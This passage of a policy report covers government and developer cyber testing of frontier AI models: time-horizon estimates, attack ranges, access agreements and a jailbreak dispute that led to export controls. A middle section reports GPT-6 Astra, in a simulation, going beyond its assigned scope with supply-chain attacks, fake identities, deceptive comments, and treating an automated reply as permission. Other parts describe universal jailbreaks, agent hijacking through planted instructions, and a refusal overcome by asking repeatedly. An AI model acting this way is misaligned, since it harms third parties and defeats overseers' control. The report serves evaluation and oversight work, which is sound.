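| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Not solved in any attempt | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 11 completed runs | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 12 runs | 73.1 million used in the median run |

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differ about as much as some separately named models do. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Four closed models then on general release had solved the range at least once, and the best two had solved it in six and seven of ten attempts. No model had finished the range before April, but within about three months finishing it had become fairly ordinary for the strongest models.

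### The time horizon

The success rate in one grade of task doesn't show the overall pace of progress well, because models eventually complete nearly all the tasks in that grade. UK AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would take, regardless of how long the model takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, so UK AISI expected it to complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the tasks in its narrow suite.

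UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute measures models' performance on narrow cyber tasks. The institute defines each task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the whole suite with a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the institute can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate is 80%.

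UK AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date, then estimating how long the horizons take to double. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the revised rate.

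Leaving out any single model moved the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software engineering, and UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from its results. METR's results support the estimate, but they are not fully independent confirmation because the two groups tested many of the same models on related skills.

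Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and the measure became unreliable. Testers need tasks that a model fails fairly often to find the point at which it succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed the token limit. With so few failures, testers can't tell whether a model's horizon is just above 12 hours or several times as long.

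The limit of 2.5 million tokens lowers success rates, which UK AISI says would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. It also gives old and new models the same allowance. But recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the limit probably hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower than it is. UK AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The doubling time of 4.7 months is therefore best understood as the rate under one fixed set-up, which attackers don't have to use.

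### CAISI's method and the assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI's published cyber results mostly concern Chinese models that were already available. CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. It tested the model on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones.

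In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, the next model in Moonshot's Kimi series. Moonshot had released it on July 16 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by July 27. The two institutes reported on July 23. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones, with CAISI's method for placing many models on one scale.

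That scale is adapted from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 76% chance with 200 more points, and about a 91% chance (odds of ten to one) with 400 more.

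The method lets CAISI compare models that didn't all take the same tests, which is useful when new benchmarks replace old ones every few months. It works less well when a model has taken very few tests. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests that the institutes could run, so they placed it on the scale using only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench and gave it a wider margin of error. The wider margin only partly solves the problem, because a model could be unusually good or bad at exploiting browser flaws compared with its other hacking skills.

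Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 earned all its points for partial progress. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

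On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The same conclusion about Mythos Preview had been major news a few months earlier.

The institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the American models before testing them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of capability, but it probably exaggerates the difference in what an ordinary attacker could get from each model. The public could ask Kimi K3 for this kind of help directly, while the public versions of the American models had their safeguards on.

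### Available models and unreleased ones

An institute can test a model that is already available without the developer's cooperation, and other researchers can check the results. If the weights are public, they can do so on exactly the same version years later. Safeguards are rarely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, but the institute got past this by asking again a few times. The cost can also be low. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

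The drawback is that the result comes too late to affect the release. This matters most for models with public weights, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded or monitor how they use them. But defenders can still use the tests to estimate how long they have before open models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on narrow tasks and from just under seven months earlier on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

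Testing an unreleased model lets the developer strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the developer may still be changing the model during testing. UK AISI's first published results on Mythos Preview, in April, described an older, weaker checkpoint. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that Anthropic's partners received the newer one, so the April results understated what some organisations could already use.

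The public may also have to wait for the findings. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released product had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about what ordinary customers could do with the model, but it casts little doubt on the capability UK AISI measured, because the institute had deliberately switched the safeguards off.

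The NSA is leading work on a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Its tasks are much less likely than those in public benchmarks to end up in a model's training data, a concern OpenAI had about Astra's score on ExploitBench. But outsiders can't use scores they never see to judge whether the NSA and UK AISI would rate the same model similarly.

### GPT-6 Astra outside its assigned task

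The tests described so far measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of what GPT-6 Astra would do when its instructions limited it to certain targets. The institute ran the test in a simulation before the model's public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

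Astra had to carry out a security test in a simulated world where some software was outside the test's scope. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack on such software, planting malicious code in a project that other people's systems rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

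Unclear instructions may explain some of Astra's behaviour, but not all of it. UK AISI then reworded the task so that it explicitly limited the model to a list of local systems, but Astra still completed an occasional attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This makes the result harder to judge. An agent that stops to ask is easier to control, and a human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But companies run agents so that nobody has to answer their questions, and an agent could realistically get a vague automatic reply.

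The difference between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% reflects both hacking skill and the tendency to leave the assigned task, because UK AISI counted only completed attacks. Sol is less skilled at hacking and may have started some attacks that it couldn't finish. Astra's higher rate is still more dangerous in practice, but it doesn't show that Astra was nearly five times as likely to try to break the rules.

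UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack more freely than it would on a live network because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. After reviewing transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour and that sandboxing and monitoring might also be needed.

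OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence was a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both findings could easily be true, because OpenAI's simulation used the everyday work of programmers, where an attack would rarely help, while UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to build situations in which an attack was tempting. A model could improve on average and still get worse in those situations, and the second result seems more important for cyber risk.

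UK AISI acknowledges that modelling tests on past incidents, as it does, can find more failures of the same kind but is unlikely to reveal a kind that no earlier model has shown.

### Networks that defend themselves

For most of 2026, the biggest limitation of UK AISI's range results was that nobody defended the networks. In April the institute said that these ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and that it would build new ones with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of attack) and real-time incident response.

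Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, delivers part of that plan. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. The defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines.

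The model starts on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login details. Its goal is to recover the NT hash of the research network's main administrator account. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that gives an intruder much the same access as the password itself. UK AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. The two newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models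 do in its earlier ranges.

Both Astra models have perfect scores on Zero Energy, far above Sol's. Their scores are therefore little help in ranking them against each other, but their runs differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run of all took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several features of the set-up made the attack easier than it should have been. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the institute described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". UK AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. One was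 Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets, and stealing a login secret was the goal of the test. The machines also lacked the latest security updates, and the network was entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely heavily on cloud services.

The models had no internet access, no human help and no harness designed to get the most out of them, which probably held them back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' ability, but the success rate shouldn't be treated as a floor for attacks on real companies, since a well-run company would have fixed the router and have people watching the network.

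The most important remaining gap is the lack of a security team. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no human or AI responds to an intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

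UK AISI has also looked for evidence outside simulations. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used models to search the institute's own cloud platform, a real system in daily use, for configuration mistakes. The exercise tested how well models can help a defender, but no attacker took part.

The institute plans to improve Zero Energy by isolating its parts more strictly and by testing two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should show whether the Astra models can gain on their own the access that the router mistake gave them. A range with a working security team would need different scoring, because the tester would have to record when the defenders noticed the intruder and whether they shut it out. A median run of 15 hours would give an alert team plenty of time to do both, but a five-hour run overnight might not.

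## How access and testing work are divided between developers and governments

A government institute can test a released model with roughly the access a customer has, but it can test an unreleased one only if the developer provides access. Developers do this under voluntary agreements, and the published terms leave most practical details open.

### The terms of the agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements on access and testing with the institute that later became CAISI. The main term, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was access to "major new models" from each company "prior to and following their public release". That wording doesn't specify which models count as major or how long before release access must start. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder. They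 had no provision for telling the public about the tests, and other leading developers weren't part of them.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release and do related research with the developers. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

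Classified settings let testers use secret knowledge, such as a method that American intelligence has seen a foreign state use. NIST's announcement doesn't explain how a model gets into such a setting. The developer might copy the weights onto a government machine, which creates another place they could be stolen from. Or it might connect approved officials to its own servers, which leaves it with more control. The announcement also doesn't mention a minimum time for testing, a rule about which checkpoint the developer must supply, or a power to delay a release.

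By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. That total covers tests before and after release, and NIST gave no breakdown by developer, model or subject. Two rounds of tests on one model might count as two evaluations. The total is good evidence that CAISI does substantial testing, but not that it tests most American frontier models before their release.

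### GPT-5.5 from OpenAI to the two institutes

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to both CAISI and UK AISI before releasing it in April 2026, and then described what each had received. This makes the handover unusually well documented, though the documentation still has gaps at every step.

OpenAI did not say when it gave the US government early access to GPT-5.5. An OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the government had received it, Rozen reported on May 5 in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. The model was already on sale by then. Anthropic briefed American and British officials around the time it announced Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. For GPT-5.6, private testing firms had access from June 3, 36 days before OpenAI published its system card, but the company gave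 no starting date for UK AISI. Executive Order 14409 has since asked developers to give the government a 30-day window.

Each institute received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. OpenAI described one as representative of the launch version, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI didn't identify either by number or date, or explain how closely the first matched the version customers later used. These details matter because a later checkpoint can be considerably stronger, as Shah reported of Mythos Preview.

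OpenAI didn't describe how the institutes connected to GPT-5.5 either. With GPT-5.6, it gave private testers a connection that behaved like the product but also showed how the safeguards had labelled each message. If a model stays on the developer's servers during testing, the developer may be able to see the tester's tasks. This is a serious problem if the test is supposed to stay secret, though a small one for a public benchmark.

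CAISI's specialists probed the launch version by hand and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the launch version refused a request. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of what a model can do, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get, because a customer couldn't have switched checkpoints. OpenAI also didn't specify whether its classifiers, which can block answers even when the model doesn't refuse, were running during these tests.

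OpenAI published little about the technical help it gave the institutes with GPT-5.5. It published more about its help with GPT-5.6, which included letting UK AISI read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. UK AISI could also read Sol's full reasoning, but it had not had the same access to GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so any comparison in its sabotage tests that relied on reading the models' reasoning was uncertain. When a developer gives more help with each new model, testers can test that model better but have more difficulty comparing it with older ones.

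UK AISI told OpenAI that it had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response, but then gave UK AISI a version with a configuration fault, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its private testers, but those came from separate campaigns. When the model went on sale, no outside party had confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the flaw UK AISI found.

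OpenAI was also the first to publish results from both institutes, in its own summary. UK AISI followed with a separate report. Willison (2026) noted the report on April 30 and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was by then generally available. According to The Decoder, the report included the failed check on the safeguards, so OpenAI and UK AISI agree on this awkward point.

OpenAI's summary and UK AISI's later report give some different scores for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's summary, the model solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts and ranked second among all models on expert tasks, with a 66.7% success rate. In UK AISI's report, it solved the range twice in ten attempts and scored 71.4% on expert tasks, ahead of Mythos Preview. UK AISI may have run more attempts or corrected its scoring. The margin of error on the expert tasks was about 16 percentage points, so neither ranking is strong evidence of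 which model was better, but which model seemed ahead would depend on which account someone read.

The only available account of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's summary, which contains no scores. According to the summary, the model did better than earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a test of finding vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand, they saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI evidently didn't omit this finding to suit its own view that GPT-5.5 was a step up in cyber capability, but readers can't tell what else CAISI told the company.

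### Flaws that government testers found and developers fixed

The clearest documented case is from July 2025 and concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product.

CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its team bypassed those protections with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business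 day of CAISI's report.

CyberScoop writes that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws couldn't be exploited, whereas OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI. Either way, a tester who had examined only the software or only the model would probably have dismissed the flaws. The case supports giving government testers continued access to a product, but the product was already public, so the test did not stop a dangerous release.

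UK AISI began its work on the same product before release. From May 2025, it attacked the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These tests covered biological misuse, but the procedure was much like the later one for cyber. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round of attacks.

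UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product, including settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

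CAISI and UK AISI also helped Anthropic. NIST reported that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result of research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with UK AISI.

A fix for a software flaw is easier to trust than a fix for a jailbreak. After a software fix, testers can rerun the old attack and see it fail, but a jailbreak is often one wording among many, and blocking it may leave similar ones open. UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. These seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, which made them more useful to an attacker than jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers.

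The public record probably makes this process look more successful than it is, because developers and institutes have reasons to publicize flaws they have fixed and good security reasons not to disclose those they haven't.

### Who measured what

The table shows the published cyber tests of three models. It counts the work of a developer's contractors as the developer's own.

| Model | Developer and its contractors | CAISI | UK AISI |
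|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI: capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench, a cyber range of 15 scenarios, VulnLMP. Irregular: Atomic Challenges, CyScenarioBench | Capture-the-flag tasks, a vulnerability-discovery benchmark, probing by specialists | Narrow tasks, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, attacks on safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI: capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench, VulnLMP, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro. Irregular: FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges | No cyber result in OpenAI's system card | Expert tasks, The Last Ones, a range called Doing Life, attacks on safeguards |
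| Mythos Preview | Anthropic: its internal tests, Cybench, exploits against real software | No result of its own published | Narrow tasks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, with a second checkpoint tested later |

Developers and governments often run tests that look alike but measure different things. OpenAI and UK AISI, for instance, both tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges. OpenAI used 15 fairly short scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15. UK AISI used one 32-step chain and counted how many attempts reached the end. OpenAI's method better shows which skills a model has, while UK AISI's better shows whether the model can combine them reliably.

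OpenAI's range also included a penalty that UK AISI's range, The Last Ones, lacked. In one scenario, the model had to learn a network's detection rules and then evade them, and it was locked out for a time if it set off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed, while the two earlier models in OpenAI's comparison had failed. OpenAI reported no results from its own range for Sol, so readers had to rely on UK AISI for published range results on that model. OpenAI didn't say whether the two had agreed to divide the work this way.

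The overlap in short tasks is closer to duplication. OpenAI, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI all gave GPT-5.5 short hacking exercises, and the model did very well on most of them, so another near-perfect score would add very little information.

OpenAI and government institutes have both run ExploitBench. OpenAI tested Sol, and two weeks later UK AISI and CAISI used the benchmark to compare Kimi K3 with American models. Sol's reported score was about two points above the institutes' average for the leading American models. This is some reassurance that OpenAI ran the test properly, though comparing one model with an average is a loose check. The institutes also had to run the test themselves to make their comparison, because OpenAI had no reason to test a Chinese competitor.

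### Work that only one side can do

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't easily run. OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with Sol in place of GPT-5.5 to predict how often the new model would produce forbidden content, which required access to customers' conversations. It also built classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model while it writes an answer. An outside tester can attack such a classifier, but would need deep access to the model to build one or find out why it failed. A developer can also test checkpoints throughout training, long before release.

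A government can compare unreleased models from competing developers, which no company would willingly hand to a rival. It can also design tests around classified knowledge of real attackers and their targets. But then developers can't check the scoring, and officials may be unable to explain a weakness to an engineer who has no security clearance. In its account of the 2026 agreements, NIST doesn't explain how a finding from a classified test would reach the people who have to fix the weakness.

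### Whether repeating tests is worth the cost

The AI blogger thezvi argues in *GPT 5.5* that every leading developer should run every test that any of them runs, which would make the results more reliable and allow comparisons between companies. He also thought OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.5 were so limited that they could miss a new danger.

Repeating tests mainly takes up people's time. The computing for an automated attempt is fairly cheap, but designing a new cyber range takes months, and someone has to read the transcripts to check that a high score did not come from cheating. If CAISI's specialists repeat a developer's tests, they have less time for work that nobody else can do.

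Each tester who receives a powerful model with weakened safeguards also adds a safety risk. In August 2026, after mishaps at two of its outside testers, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of tests and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned clearer rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI was still working out these basic terms of access two years after its first agreement with the US government.

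Outside testers have found problems that developers missed, such as the way CAISI found into ChatGPT Agent. Outside checks matter even more because developers have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to rate their own models Critical.

Automated benchmarks take little work to repeat, so an institute can run a few of them to check a developer's figures. It is better to divide specialists' work than to repeat it, unless a release depends on the result. By that standard, testers in 2026 concentrated on the wrong tests. Four organizations gave GPT-5.5 short hacking tasks, but neither institute published a repeat of VulnLMP, the test OpenAI mainly relied on to rule out Critical capability in both GPT-5.5 and Sol. The closest equivalent was FrontierCyber, which also tests for unknown flaws, and Irregular ran it for OpenAI.

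### When two tests are independent

A second test is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the first test's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that two tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each test's misses come from one shared fault, both will miss it about 11% of the time. If they share every fault, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second test adds nothing.

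Testers who use the same tasks can get the same errors in their results. If a model has seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, its score will be too high no matter who runs the test. Likewise, any tester who used the faulty public grader for SEC-Bench Pro would have understated the model's ability.

A shared harness can have a similar effect. If the developer's harness lacks a tool the model needs, a government tester who borrows it will reproduce the developer's failure and may take this as confirmation of the developer's result. A different harness makes the check more independent, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the harness or from a mistake.

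Contractors' roles are harder for outsiders to trace. Irregular tests models for OpenAI, and UK AISI drew on joint research with Irregular when setting its token budgets. In July 2026 a configuration mistake in Irregular's test environment gave OpenAI models unintended internet access, and Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, points to Irregular as the common source of incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three companies had hired the same outside tester, so a single mistake like this could distort several developers' scores at once, since a model with internet access might look up help.

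UK AISI built The Last Ones with the security company SpecterOps, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Using a contractor this way seems unobjectionable as long as the institute runs and scores the tests itself, but it would be more concerning if the same firm also prepared a developer for those tests.

The two institutes' tests of GPT-5.5 also shared a weakness, because OpenAI chose the checkpoints for both. If the "representative" checkpoint had been weaker than the released model, both institutes would have underestimated the model. It would be better to give all testers the same checkpoint, so that their results can be compared, and have someone confirm afterwards that it matches the released model. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 doesn't mention such a check.

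### How CAISI and UK AISI share the work

The two institutes have kept working together since their joint tests in late 2024. NIST says they are developing best practices for AI measurement and standards.

In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI supplied its cyber range, The Last Ones, and CAISI supplied its scale for comparing models, so neither had to build its own version of the other's tool. They also reached one conclusion instead of two that might have needed reconciling. However, a joint report counts as only one assessment for a reader who wants independent confirmation. UK AISI planned to run its own standard tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, which would give a partly separate check.

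The institutes reported to OpenAI on different aspects of GPT-5.5. Both covered short hacking tasks, but only CAISI's published work included a vulnerability-discovery benchmark and assessments of biological risk, while UK AISI provided the range results and the attacks on cyber safeguards. This division looks sensible, but there is no public evidence that the institutes planned it or that either saw the other's full results before the release. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing by specialists from across the US government, and none of the published terms provide for sharing those results with Britain.

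Sharing also depends on both institutes having access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 even after a US government review led it to limit that model to selected American organizations, so an American restriction alone wouldn't explain the change. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after an incident during UK AISI's testing in July, which may have been a factor. CAISI can't easily fill the gap for the public, because UK AISI has published a longer series of results to compare a new model with.

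## Two model releases before the American testing procedure was ready

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to set up a voluntary procedure for testing frontier models before release, which put the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic released its next models one week into that period, and OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two and a half weeks later. Officials thought both companies' models were too capable at hacking to ignore, so they intervened without a procedure to follow, issuing a legal order to Anthropic and making a request to OpenAI.

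### The bypass that Amazon found

On June 9, Anthropic released the same model as two products. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

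A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that the release was coming and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had approved the deployment. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It is unclear which duty they meant, since the order was voluntary and the agencies had not yet written the procedure.

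Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government, apparently almost by accident. Amazon told Anthropic first. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

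### Ninety minutes' notice

Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, as Semafor reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same conversations. Amodei did argue that the jailbreak was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn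 immediately could easily have taken that as a refusal.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

The order didn't mention American users, but Anthropic had no practical way to keep serving them. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because Anthropic also had to deny access to its own foreign employees and to users such as a Canadian working in Chicago. The order took effect immediately, and the company couldn't reliably check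 its users' nationality in real time.

Even checking passports at Anthropic's login page would have missed many users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build such models into their own tools, which automatically pass on requests from employees and contractors. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

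### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic complied but argued that the government had overreacted. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would set a standard that no frontier model could meet. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

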